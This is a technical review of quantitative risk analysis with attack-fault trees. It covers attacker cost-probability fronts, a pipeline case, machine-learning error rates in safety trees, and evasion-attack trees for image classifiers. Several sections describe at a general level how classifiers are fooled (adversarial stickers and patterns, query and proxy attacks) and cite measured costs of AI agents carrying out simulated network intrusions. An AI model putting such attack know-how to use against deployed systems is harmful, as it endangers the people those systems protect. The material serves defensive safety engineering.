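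In the model, an attack step always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. To represent a step that sometimes fails, the analyst uses an AND gate to join it to an extra leaf that has a probability and whose outcome the attacker cannot observe in advance. For example, the patterned jacket becomes "wear the jacket" AND "the jacket works", where the second leaf has probability 0.3. If the attacker sees whether the jacket worked before deciding on the laser, the best strategy is to use the laser only when the jacket has failed. If each method costs 10, this strategy succeeds with probability 0.44 and costs at most 20, with an average cost of 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.

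The older calculations are special cases. A tree with only failures has a single point on its front, the probability of the top event at cost 0. A tree with only attack steps has two points, one for doing nothing and one for the cheapest successful attack, which has probability 1.

### One system, three attackers

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's example is a system with two components. Each component stops working only if a failure and an attack both hit it, and losing one component is enough to stop the system:

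f = (f1 ∧ a1) ∨ (f2 ∧ a2).

Each failure has probability 0.5 and each attack costs 10.

An attacker who must act before the failures occur has three sensible options. Doing nothing never succeeds. Attacking one component costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Attacking both costs 20 and succeeds if at least one component fails, which has probability 0.75.

An attacker who sees the failures first has 256 strategies, because there are four possible observations and four possible responses to each. The best strategy is to attack a component that has failed and do nothing if neither has. It also succeeds with probability 0.75, but it never costs more than 10. Its average cost is 7.5, because a quarter of the time neither component has failed and the attacker does nothing.

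An attacker who sees f1 but not f2 can do almost as well as one who sees both. Attacking the first component if it has failed, and the second otherwise, succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and always costs 10. Seeing f2 as well saves the attacker 2.5 on average but does not make success more likely.

Under expected cost, the attacker can also choose a strategy at random. For example, attacking only half of a large number of such systems halves the success probability to 0.375 and the expected cost to 3.75. The Pareto front is then a line between the best strategies instead of a set of separate points. Randomizing does not help under maximum cost, because the expensive case can still happen.

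The same analysis works for the car with a camera and a radar, where f = A ∨ ((B ∨ D) ∧ (C ∨ E)). In this example, dazzling the camera (D) costs $100 and jamming the radar (E) costs $300. Both prices are invented. The failure probabilities are the same as before, 0.01 for the power supply and 0.1 for each sensor.

| Budget per car | Success probability, failures hidden | Success probability, failures visible | Average cost, failures visible |
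|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | $0 |
| $100 | 0.109 | 0.109 | $9 |
| $300 | 0.109 | 0.198 | $36 |
| $400 | 1 | 1 | $356 |

With $300, an attacker who knows which sensor is dead can disable whichever sensor still works, which nearly doubles the chance of success. With $100, this knowledge does not make success more likely, but it cuts the average cost from $100 to $9 because the attacker leaves most cars alone. The model assigns no cost to inspections, even if the attacker has to inspect a hundred cars to find ten with a dead radar. The averages in the last column are therefore too low for anyone who cannot read a car's faults remotely.

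### From decision diagram to decision process

Listing every strategy soon becomes impossible, and the problem is at least as hard as calculating a fault tree's probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg starts from the binary decision diagram of the structure function. The diagram's tests must follow the order in which the attacker learns things, so a failure the attacker sees before deciding on a step comes before that step. This leaves the analyst fewer orders to choose from when trying to keep the diagram small.

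The diagram then has two kinds of test. The branch taken at a failure is random, while at an attack step the attacker chooses the branch and incurs a cost if the step happens. This makes the diagram a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. Because it has no loops, a program can solve it in one pass from the bottom up.

Each node of the diagram gets a list of options, and each option is a pair (probability of success, cost):

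1. The end node for "no top event" gets (0, 0), and the end node for "top event" gets (1, 0).
2. A node for an attack step gets all the options of the branch where the attacker skips the step, plus all the options of the branch where the attacker performs it, with the step's cost added.
3. A node for a failure with probability π combines every option (p₀, c₀) from the branch without the failure with every option (p₁, c₁) from the branch with it. The new probability is (1 − π) × p₀ + π × p₁. The new cost is the larger of c₀ and c₁ for maximum cost, or (1 − π) × c₀ + π × c₁ for expected cost.
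4. At every node, the program discards each option that another option beats on one measure without being worse on the other. For expected cost, it also discards options that a random mixture of two others would beat.

In the two-component example with the order f1, f2, a1, a2, the attacker has two options if only one component has failed: do nothing, (0, 0), or attack it, (1, 10). The options are the same if both have failed, because a second attack would be wasted.

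One level up, at the test of f2, the options are (0, 0) and (0.5, 10) if f1 has not occurred. If f1 has occurred, the combinations are (0, 0), (0.5, 10) and (1, 10), and the program discards (0.5, 10) because (1, 10) has a higher probability at the same cost. At the top, the combinations are (0, 0), (0.25, 10), (0.5, 10) and (0.75, 10), and the program keeps only the first and last. With the attack steps first in the order, the same procedure returns the three options of an attacker who has to act without knowing which failures have occurred.

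The two theorems that state this procedure give the weight π to the branch where the failure has not occurred, which appears to be a misprint. The error does not affect the example, since both weights are 0.5. If each failure had probability 0.1, an attacker who sees the failures would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for a cost of 10, but the printed formula gives 0.99. The definition of the decision process and a lemma in the appendix assign the weights correctly, so an implementation should follow those.

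The procedure does not require a coherent structure function, so in principle it can handle a tree with NOT gates, such as one for the door lock.

### The pipeline

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on a version of the pipeline that Kriaa modeled. The tree has 50 nodes, its decision diagram has 66, and the calculation took 80 milliseconds. He counts 2³¹ possible strategies, about two billion, of which four are Pareto-optimal under maximum cost, where cost is the attacker's expected time, apparently in days.

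| Cost | Probability of pollution | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | nothing, so only accidents can cause a spill |
| 346 | 0.004 | performs six steps that cause a spill only if one particular failure also occurs |
| 541 | 0.0538 | performs a longer attack that still depends on chance |
| 546 | 1 | completes an attack that needs no accident |

The mixed attack takes nearly a year's work and raises the probability by only 0.0019, which is little gain for the time. The last five days raise it from about one in twenty to certainty. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg concludes that an attacker will usually choose the last option unless the budget has a hard limit. The pipeline's main protection is therefore the time an attack takes. Anything that reliably stops an attacker before day 546 keeps the probability of pollution at 0.0538 or below.

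Under expected cost, only the first and last options remain, and the last takes an average of about 545 days. An attacker with many such pipelines and an average of 346 days for each could carry out the full attack on 63 percent of them and leave the rest alone. The average probability of pollution would then be about 0.64, compared with 0.004 for the mixed attack on every pipeline.

The probability of 1 applies to an attacker who has already decided to attack and can keep going for a year and a half. It is not comparable with Kriaa's one-year probability of 0.0618, which includes an estimate of how often attacks begin.

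The model leaves out a good deal:

- The dynamic gates of Kumar and Stoelinga's earlier tree serve only to determine the order in which failures and attack steps happen.
- The failure probabilities cover only one year, but the attack that takes 541 days gives the pipeline half as long again in which to fail, so 0.0538 is probably too low.
- Each attack step takes exactly its average time. The times add up, even if several people could work on different steps at once.
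- An attacker whom the defender detects tries the same step again 30 days later. Detection therefore costs time but never ends an attack, which makes the certain success in the last row less surprising.

No other method computes this front for attack-fault trees, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg could not compare running times directly.

### Retrying and changing route

The extra leaf "the jacket works" has one value for the whole attack, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a step. Skenderagić's 2024 bachelor's thesis, *Modelling and Analysing Cybersecurity Risks Using Attack Fault Trees and Game Theory*, builds on Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method and lets attackers retry. Its example is GridShield, which reduces the power of electric car chargers when the local grid is overloaded. The attacker has to disable three receivers at the chargers by jamming them, replaying old commands or using an insider.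 Skenderagić wrote the tree by hand as a decision process for PRISM, a model checker for systems with chance and choice, and assumed all the costs and probabilities.

| Budget | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.359 |
| 50 | 0.354 | 0.641 |
| 100 | 0.354 | 0.928 |
| 300 | not reported | 0.9999 |

Without retries, a budget above 20 does not improve the attacker's chance of success. With retries, an attacker with a large enough budget almost always succeeds. The first row looks wrong because it shows a lower chance of success with retries, even though an attacker is free not to retry. The model probably applies the retry penalty even to a first attempt.

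The rise in the attacker's probability of success toward 1 also depends on the retries being independent. That is doubtful for a patterned jacket, since a network that recognized the pedestrian wearing it once will probably do so again in the same light.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's nested sets also fix the order in which the attacker considers the steps. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026), the attacker chooses the order, sees whether each attempt succeeds, and can switch routes and return later. Each attempt takes time, repeated failures never improve the odds, and the target locks the attacker out after a set number of failures. An attack that succeeds after time T is worth e^(−λT) to the attacker, where λ is the rate at which delay reduces the value, and a failed attack is worth nothing.

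Such an attacker has exponentially many possible plans, but Tan and colleagues proved that the best one is to give every available step a priority number and always try the step with the highest number. A program can compute these numbers in polynomial time if the routes consist only of steps in series and in parallel.

One of their examples shows why shared steps matter here too. The attacker can either take a slow route that always succeeds and takes 2.5 units of time, or start with a 1-unit step that always succeeds and allows 20 quick attempts, each taking 0.1 units and succeeding one time in ten. If the analyst draws the 20 attempts as separate routes, each with its own copy of the first step, the slow route looks best, with a value of 0.082. An attacker who performs the first step only once can get 0.177.

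This model does not include accidental failures, and each step can appear in only one place. It also returns a single value instead of a front, so the analyst has to choose λ in advance. *Expected cost analysis of attack-defense trees* (Eisentraut and Křetínský, 2019) had already treated the attack as a series of decisions to calculate the probability of success, the expected cost, and the probability of success for a given maximum cost. None of these methods replaces Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's front for a system where the attacker waits for something to fail.

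### Which inputs an analyst can obtain

Hardware failure probabilities are the easiest input to obtain. The sets Q_a require no numbers. Engineers who know the design can usually say whether a dead radar can be detected from outside the car or over its data connection, and the car example suggests that this is useful to know. The success probability of an attack on a learned component can also be partly measured by trying the attack on the network in a laboratory.

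Attacker cost is the hardest input to estimate. Kriaa assumed that an attacker needs about three days on average to get into one of the pipeline's telemetry units and understand the system. The lowest-cost useful attack on Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's Pareto front takes 346 days. The two models divide the attack into different steps, but the gap is so wide that there is little reason to trust either figure.

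Some attack costs can now be measured because AI agents can carry out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results from a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per run, not per success, and the cheapest model did not get as far as the others. In a tree, each model could be a separate attack step under an OR gate, with its own price and chance of success.

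Such figures go out of date quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that by December both models had solved a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards switched off, and the July networks had no active defenders, so a real attack may cost more.

In *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield*, Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues (2026), including Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, use no numbers and call accurate figures for attacker effort "hard to impossible to obtain". Experts rate each failure's probability and each attack step's effort as low, medium or high. A minimal cut set gets the lowest probability among its failures and the highest effort among its attack steps. Unlike Steiner and Liggesmeyer, Soltani and colleagues rate failures as well as attacks, and they don't add or multiply ratings, because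 a rule such as "low plus low is medium" would be arbitrary.

Because of this caution, five unlikely failures count the same as one. Suppose an overload requires at least k of ten GridShield receivers to fail, and each can fail in two ways. Raising k from 3 to 5 makes the system safer, but it also increases the number of these cut sets from 960 to 8,064 without changing their ratings, so the system looks worse. Soltani and colleagues point out this problem themselves and advise analysts to look at the cut sets as well as the ratings. Rating each cut set separately also leaves out what an attacker gains by seeing the failures first, because that gain comes from choosing between the sets.

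Ranges are a compromise between ratings and exact numbers. *How hard can it be?* (2024) lets an analyst enter the cost of exploiting a software flaw as a range from 2 to 10. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) also records how plausible each value in a range is, and *QuADTool* (2024) limits how far errors in estimated leaf values can distort the result. All three work on attack trees or attack-defense trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg leaves uncertain inputs to future work.

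His method already allows a simple version. Raising the cost of a step never helps the attacker, so calculating the front once with every cost at its lowest plausible value and once with every cost at its highest gives limits on the true front. In the car example, suppose the jammer could cost from $150 to $900 and everything else stays the same. An attacker with $400 then succeeds with certainty at the low price and with probability 0.109 at the high price, whether or not the failures are visible. This manufacturer would learn more from finding out what a jammer costs than from a better estimate of how often the radar breaks.

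## Errors of learned components as events in the tree

Leaf B of the car's tree, "the camera fails", has had a single probability until now. That suits a sensor that breaks, but automated cars often go wrong when nothing is broken. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites a study of test disengagements, in which a supervised automated car stops driving itself. Faults explained only 14 percent of the cases investigated, while 69 percent came from functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as built but is not good enough for the circumstances. An analyst who adds the leaf "the detector misses the pedestrian" therefore has to decide what kind of event it is.

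### Four causes of one missed pedestrian

| Cause | Example | Kind of leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input that the model handles badly | dark clothing in heavy rain | basic failure, with a probability that depends on conditions |
| Random hardware fault | radiation flips a bit in the computer's memory | basic failure, with a failure rate |
| Induced hardware fault | an attacker flips the bit on purpose | attack step |
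| Evasion or data poisoning | a patterned jacket; mislabeled training images | attack step |

Car makers treat the first two causes under separate standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module that needs no special measures under ISO 26262 can still miss objects when all its hardware works. In ISO 21448 terms, the rain and the dark clothing are a triggering condition, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes as a combination of circumstances that activates an insufficiency.

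The flipped bit is the most familiar of the four, because engineers can measure how often memory chips fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to applying hardware methods to AI because they rely on measured random failures of parts with a clear function and overlook failures that arise from the system as a whole. The objection is fair, since a detector can perform exactly as its tests predicted even in a car that is dangerous as a whole. An analyst can still give the detector a leaf with a probability, but cannot take that probability from a table of failure rates.

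An attacker can induce a fault that flips the same bit as radiation would, but the chip's failure rate cannot be used to estimate the probability of an induced fault. Most random flips also do little harm, whereas an attacker can look for a harmful one.

### Where the randomness comes from

A trained model that has stopped learning is usually deterministic: the same image always produces the same output. It can nevertheless have a failure probability, because nobody knows which images it will receive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines this probability as

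P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × e(x),

where P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

The first cause is therefore neither a classic random failure, because nothing wears out and the same image will produce the same error again, nor an attack, because nobody chose the image. The error's probability also depends on both the detector and its surroundings, so it changes if the car moves to a rainier city with the same detector.

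Under recommended practice for aircraft, fault trees include only hardware failures. Pai departs from this practice by adding a leaf for insufficient performance of a learned component. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "no entry" sign. The detector examines twelve images of the sign and has to recognize it in at least six. The leaf's allowed probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

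If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, it misses seven or more of the twelve with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is well within the limit. Pai calculates that the limit would allow a miss rate of up to about 0.124 per image and sets the requirement at 0.1.

But successive images of one sign are very similar. Suppose one sign in ten is so dirty that the detector always misses it, and the detector never misses the others. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the leaf now has probability 0.1 as well, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them. Verification has to count whole approaches to a sign. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, by the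 usual formula.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections and five more lead to a crash. The leaf is then "fourteen misses in a row". If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, a given run of fourteen would have probability 10⁻¹⁴. That estimate is not credible, because whatever hid the car in the first image probably hides it in the next.

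### Error rates that change with the weather

A single error rate also hides differences between conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.2 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 3.2 percent in rain, and it rains on 10 percent of trips (all invented figures). The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.5 percent, which is more than twice the rate in dry weather and less than a sixth of the rate in rain.

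In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate the failure probability separately for each situation, such as a rainy, windy night, and weight each estimate by how often that situation occurs. Each estimate has a measure of uncertainty. For a pass-or-fail outcome, this is normally 2/(n + 2) after n observations, so it is 0.5 after two and 0.02 after 98. An engineer can then see which situations have too little data, which a single overall rate would hide. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation. This is more plausible for "rain at night" than for all driving, but it still ignores differences within a situation, such as whether a sign is dirty.

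The split also matters in a tree because an attacker can see whether it is raining. If someone jams the radar only on wet days, the camera misses the pedestrian with probability 3.2 percent rather than 0.5 percent. The weather therefore belongs, along with a failed radar, in Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's sets of events that the attacker knows before acting.

Results from one condition may not hold in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for detectors that find cars with a laser scanner. The detectors discard detections that are too uncertain, and the performance target limits the average share of false detections among the rest. Patel and Jung chose the uncertainty cutoff in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. Treating frames as independent, they found that the detectors exceeded some of the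 limits at far distance and in rain. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not get worse in rain, so it did not reveal the problem there.

Some cutoffs still met the limit after the change, but they discarded most of the correct detections. In the braking car, such a cutoff would reduce false alarms but make the car miss more pedestrians, which is a different leaf of the tree and usually a worse failure.

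But frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, neither of their two public datasets had enough to show that a detector met any of the target limits. An analyst who takes a leaf's probability from such a dataset should therefore give a wide range, even if the dataset contains many thousands of frames.

### From hazard analysis to a weighted error rate

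Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, connect the leaf to the rest of the safety analysis. Their method has four main steps:

1. Experts go through the data that passes between parts of the system and ask what would happen if it were, for example, late, wrong or missing. This is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP).
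2. They link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events, and the chains become paths in a fault tree.
3. They set a limit for the top event and work down the tree to a limit for each leaf.
4. They estimate the learned component's error rate. If it is above its limit, they retrain the model or improve other parts.

For the last step, they divide the possible inputs into small regions, each with one correct answer. The error rate is the sum of w × e over the regions, where w is the share of real inputs that fall in a region and e is the probability that the model gets a random input from that region wrong. To estimate e for a region around an image, they test the model on many slightly altered versions of the image. With large images, there are far too many regions to test them all, so they test a sample.

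They compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered images:

| Images and training | Ordinary test error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs, normal | 8.5% | 32% |
| Small photographs, adversarial | 16% | 10% |

For the photographs, the better network depends on the measure. Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the weighted error by more than two-thirds. The right figure for the leaf depends on how often real images contain disturbances like those in the test. Dong and colleagues assume that all alterations within a region are equally likely, which is convenient but may not be true of dirt, glare or rain.

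The low figures for digits also need some caution. The estimate used 70,000 images, the size of the whole dataset, so it probably included the 60,000 used to train the network.

Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, tanks and other equipment. One top event is that the vehicle comes too close to the equipment. The HAZOP traces this to the data flow from the object detector to the path planner. The detector misclassifies an object, the planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle fails to keep its distance. Suggested safeguards include acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain.

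The detector's average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.917 after normal training and 0.854 after adversarial training. For the docking cage, it fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Dong and colleagues still found the detector more reliable after adversarial training by their weighted measure. In their second case, a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss can make a detector less reliable overall.

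The paper presents part of the underwater vehicle's tree without probabilities on its leaves, so the tree shows how a misclassification leads to the hazard but not how likely the hazard is. To set the limit on the top event, the paper suggests using the performance of human divers and remote operators, but notes that there may be too few records of that performance.

Their error rate also covers only classification, and only in the first image in which an object appears. Using only the first image makes the inputs closer to independent, but the tree would need a separate leaf for the fourteen misses in a row.

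### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker can find errors that random testing would almost never reveal. For one image of a digit, Dong and colleagues estimated that a random change of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, would make the normally trained network misclassify the image with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. DeepFool, a program that searches for small changes that cause errors, made the network misclassify it with a change of only 0.32.

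A tree therefore needs two error rates for the same detector. If *a* is the share of inputs that someone has attacked, then

error = (1 − *a*) × average error on normal inputs + *a* × error on inputs chosen by an attacker.

With 0.5 percent for normal inputs and 60 percent for attacked ones (the second figure is also invented), the result is:

| Share of inputs attacked | Total error | Share of errors due to attacks |
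|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.56% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% |

When one input in a thousand is an attack, the total barely rises, and a manufacturer that tracks only the total could easily mistake the increase for noise. The last row applies to a pedestrian whom an attacker has singled out, for whom the average over other pedestrians is irrelevant.

In the tree, an OR gate joins the ordinary error to an attack branch with probability *a* × 60 percent. For *a* = 0.01, this gives 1 − 0.995 × 0.994 = 1.097 percent, compared with 1.095 percent from the formula. The results differ slightly because the OR gate calculation assumes that the two causes are independent, while an input is either attacked or not.

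A larger mistake arises if the test data already contain attacked inputs. If 1 percent of the test images are attacks not labeled as such, the measured error rate is 1.095 percent. An analyst who takes this for the error rate on normal inputs and adds the attack branch gets 0.99 × 1.095 + 0.01 × 60 ≈ 1.7 percent, which counts the attacks twice.

The analyst can avoid double counting by removing attacked images from the data used to estimate the ordinary leaf. If only the share of attacked images and the detector's error rate on them are known, the analyst can instead subtract their contribution from the mixed error rate and divide by the share of ordinary images: (1.095 − 0.01 × 60)/0.99 = 0.5 percent. Using the mixed error rate alone would also avoid double counting, but the tree could no longer show the effect of a defense against attacks.

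Pai suggests a similar split for future work, with one part of the error for robustness failures, such as those on disturbed or abnormal inputs, and another for the rest. He proposes to measure the first part by how often abnormal inputs occur, but this works better for glare than for an attacker, who can change that frequency at will. His aircraft example assumes that no adversarial changes enter the images. The weighted error of Dong and colleagues already includes disturbed images, so an analyst who adds a separate leaf for random noise would count some errors twice, but an evasion attack still needs its own branch.

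### When a human check is independent

A wrong output does no harm if someone catches it in time. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) presents a fault tree for a hospital in which a model helps physicians interpret scans. The top event is that a patient receives the wrong treatment. One path to it goes through an AND gate, which requires both that the model's output is wrong and that the physicians do not notice. The branch for faulty input contains both random variation in the scans and adversarial attacks, so it mixes two of the four causes.

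Mercolli and colleagues also give each way the process can fail three scores from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, and then multiply them. A model that is not robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, and a hardware failure gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. They stress that these numbers are only illustrative. The low score for hardware fits a computer that stops working, which is easy to notice, but not a flipped bit that silently changes an output.

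They argue that, because of the AND gate, a hospital could in principle concentrate on the physicians' review and use even an unreliable model safely, though they advise against depending on a single barrier. How much the review helps depends on whether it is independent of the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and physicians working alone overlook 10 percent of such errors. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.5 percent chance that an error occurs and is missed. But if physicians who have already seen the model's output overlook half of its errors, the correct figure is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent. The second input of the gate should therefore be the probability that physicians miss an error *given that the model has made it*, measured under their actual working conditions.

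In this hospital, the physicians use the model's output to make their decisions, so it is a poor assumption that their errors are independent of the model's. The assumption becomes more reasonable if they read the scan and record a judgment before they see the output. Even then, a faint tumor may be hard for both the model and the physician to detect.

Evasion attacks could be an exception. Mercolli and colleagues altered a scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and their model then became clearly less accurate at marking the liver. A physician who reads that scan is unlikely to make the same mistake, so an independent reading may protect better against such an attack than against errors on a faint tumor. This protection is lost if the physician only glances at the model's result, and an attacker who can edit scans freely might remove the tumor from the image entirely.

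### Finding the cause after an incident

After an accident, investigators work back through the tree from the failure to its causes. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation, which identifies causes by considering what would have happened if some events had been different. In two of the theory's three versions, every leaf of every minimal cut set that has occurred counts as a cause. If the car's power supply, camera and radar have all failed, all three count as causes, although the power failure alone would have been enough.

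The causes identified can also depend on how the tree is drawn. Caltais and colleagues show that two trees with the same structure function can give different causes, because the theory treats intermediate gates as real events. The two engineers who drew the car's power supply differently might therefore disagree about what caused an accident even though they agree on every probability.

The method starts from a list of the leaves that occurred, and with a learned component that list is the hard part. All the investigators may have is the output "no pedestrian", which any of the four causes could have produced. Since the model is deterministic, they can narrow down the causes by repeating the calculation:

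1. They run the recorded image through a clean copy of the model on another computer. If the copy detects the pedestrian, the fault was probably in the car's hardware or in its stored copy of the model.
2. They compare the car's stored copy with the original. A difference means that something has corrupted or altered it, while a match points to a passing fault. Neither result reveals whether radiation or an attacker was responsible, so they also need evidence such as access logs.
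3. If the clean copy misses the pedestrian too, the cause lies in the image or the training. They can edit the pattern on the jacket out of the image and run the model again, and search the training data for the same pattern.

The test needs the exact image that the detector received. Rounding differences between computers may also change the result in borderline cases.

Even a successful test may not settle whether there was an attack. If the detector finds the pedestrian once the pattern is removed, the pattern contributed to the miss, but the jacket may be an ordinary one whose print happened to confuse the detector. The image doesn't show intent. Without other evidence, the probability that a miss was due to an attack is the share in the last column of the earlier table, which is 11 percent if one input in a thousand is attacked and 55 percent if one in a hundred is. Investigators rarely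 know which of these attack rates is closer to the real one.

Analysts who don't recognize that an attack caused a miss may record it as an ordinary error, particularly if their only categories are faults and functional insufficiencies. The attack then raises the measured error on normal inputs, and the next analyst who adds an attack branch to the tree counts the attack a second time.

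## Attack branches for evasion and data poisoning

An attack branch can be a single leaf with one probability, such as 0.3 for the patterned jacket, but splitting it into steps separates the measured probability from the guessed ones. An attacker has to do several things before a jacket or a sticker can work, and the only part engineers can measure in a laboratory is how often the altered input fools the network.

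### An attack tree for evasion

In *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023) divide every evasion attack into two parts: computing an altered input and getting it to the model. In one of their scenarios, the attacker obtains information about a car's sign-recognition model, computes a sticker pattern and puts the stickers on a stop sign. A digital attack on the same car needs different conventional steps, because the attacker has to intercept the images between the camera and the classifier and alter them in real time.

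Each scenario in their tree has two lists below it. The first contains attack methods, which are programs that compute altered inputs, and at least one must work. The second contains the conventional steps, which must all succeed. Nodes above the scenarios sort the attacks by type, for example by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, while a query attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs. A proxy attacker trains a substitute model and hopes that altered inputs that work on it also work on the target.

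The tree has separate rules for two measures:

| Node | Attack probability | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method | measured error rate × ease of use | queries the method needs |
| List of methods | largest input | smallest input |
| Conventional step | assigned probability | queries the step needs |
| List of conventional steps | product of inputs | sum of inputs |
| Scenario | product of the two lists | sum of the two lists |
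| Attack type, root | weighted average of inputs | smallest input |

The query count leaves out white-box attacks, which need no queries.

Yamaguchi and Aoki tried this on classifiers for road signs, chest X-rays and clothing. They ran 13 attack methods, 11 of them from a public software library, and measured the error rates on 50 test images. They assigned the other numbers themselves. They gave each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and set ease of use at 0.9 for methods in the library and 0.7 for the rest. The weights for the attacker's knowledge were 0.1 for white-box, 0.3 for proxy and 0.6 for query attacks. Where there were no query attacks, the weights were 0.1 for white-box and 0.9 for proxy attacks.

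The road-sign tree has 68 nodes. Nine of its leaves are attack methods and 23 are conventional steps, so measurements affect fewer than a third of the leaves. The attack probability is 5.39 × 10⁻⁵, and an attacker without access to the model's internals needs at least 215 queries. The attack probability is 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ for the X-ray system and 1.05 × 10⁻³ for the clothing system, on which they also tested defenses:

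| Defense of the clothing system | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ |
| Less data for training a proxy | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| Harder access to queries | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training, which is meant to make a network harder to fool, raised the attack probability by half. The query limit helps explain why. It sets the probability of every query method to zero, so the remaining 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ comes from white-box and proxy attacks. Query attacks therefore account for the other 1.02 × 10⁻³, or 97 percent of the original total. By the same subtraction, adversarial training raised the figure for query attacks to 1.57 × 10⁻³ and lowered the figure for the other attacks to 1.31 × 10⁻⁵.

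Adversarial training therefore halved the risk from white-box and proxy attacks but raised the much larger risk from query attacks. Yamaguchi and Aoki trace the increase to one query method that fooled the retrained network more often than it fooled the original. One method can raise the total because the tree counts only the best method in each list.

### Problems with the evasion tree

The effect of the query limit is partly an assumption. The limit is 50 queries, the number a proxy attacker needs to learn the clothing classifier's possible outputs. All the query methods need more. SimBA, for example, reached an attack probability of 0.56 with 100 queries. But SimBA would probably still fool the classifier on some images with 50 queries, and an attacker could open a second account. A limit also makes more sense for an online shop than for a car, because someone who buys the car can show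 it as many signs as they want.

The choice between a maximum and an average matters more. Suppose white-box, proxy and query attacks succeed with probabilities 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 (invented figures). With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.002 + 0.015 + 0.06 = 0.077. A defense that cuts the success probability of query attacks to 0.01 lowers the average to 0.023, a drop of 70 percent. But an attacker who can use any of the three will switch from queries to a proxy, so the defense only halves this attacker's probability of success, from 0.1 to 0.05.

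The average can even fall when the analyst discovers a new attack, which makes the system look safer although the attacker has gained an option. If a fourth attack type succeeds with probability 0.01 and receives a tenth of the total weight, the average drops from 0.077 to 0.070.

An average is reasonable if the weights describe a population of attackers whose skill or access limits each of them to one type of attack. Even then, some will learn another type when a defense blocks theirs. If all the query attackers in the clothing example switched to the other two types in the existing proportions, the attack probability under the query limit would be up to 2.5 times as high, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. That is still a fifteenth of the original figure, so the limit would remain the best single defense in the table.

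The size of the results depends largely on the assigned numbers. If each conventional step is given a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, two steps multiply a scenario's probability by between 0.0001 and 0.01. This hundredfold range could easily account for the twentyfold difference between the clothing and road-sign systems. Yamaguchi and Aoki suggest taking the probabilities of conventional steps from sources such as annual crime reports, but the error rates are per image, so it is unclear whether 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ is a probability per year or per attempt. It therefore cannot be compared with a limit on accidents per hour. Comparing defenses for one system is more reliable, because most of the assigned numbers stay the same.

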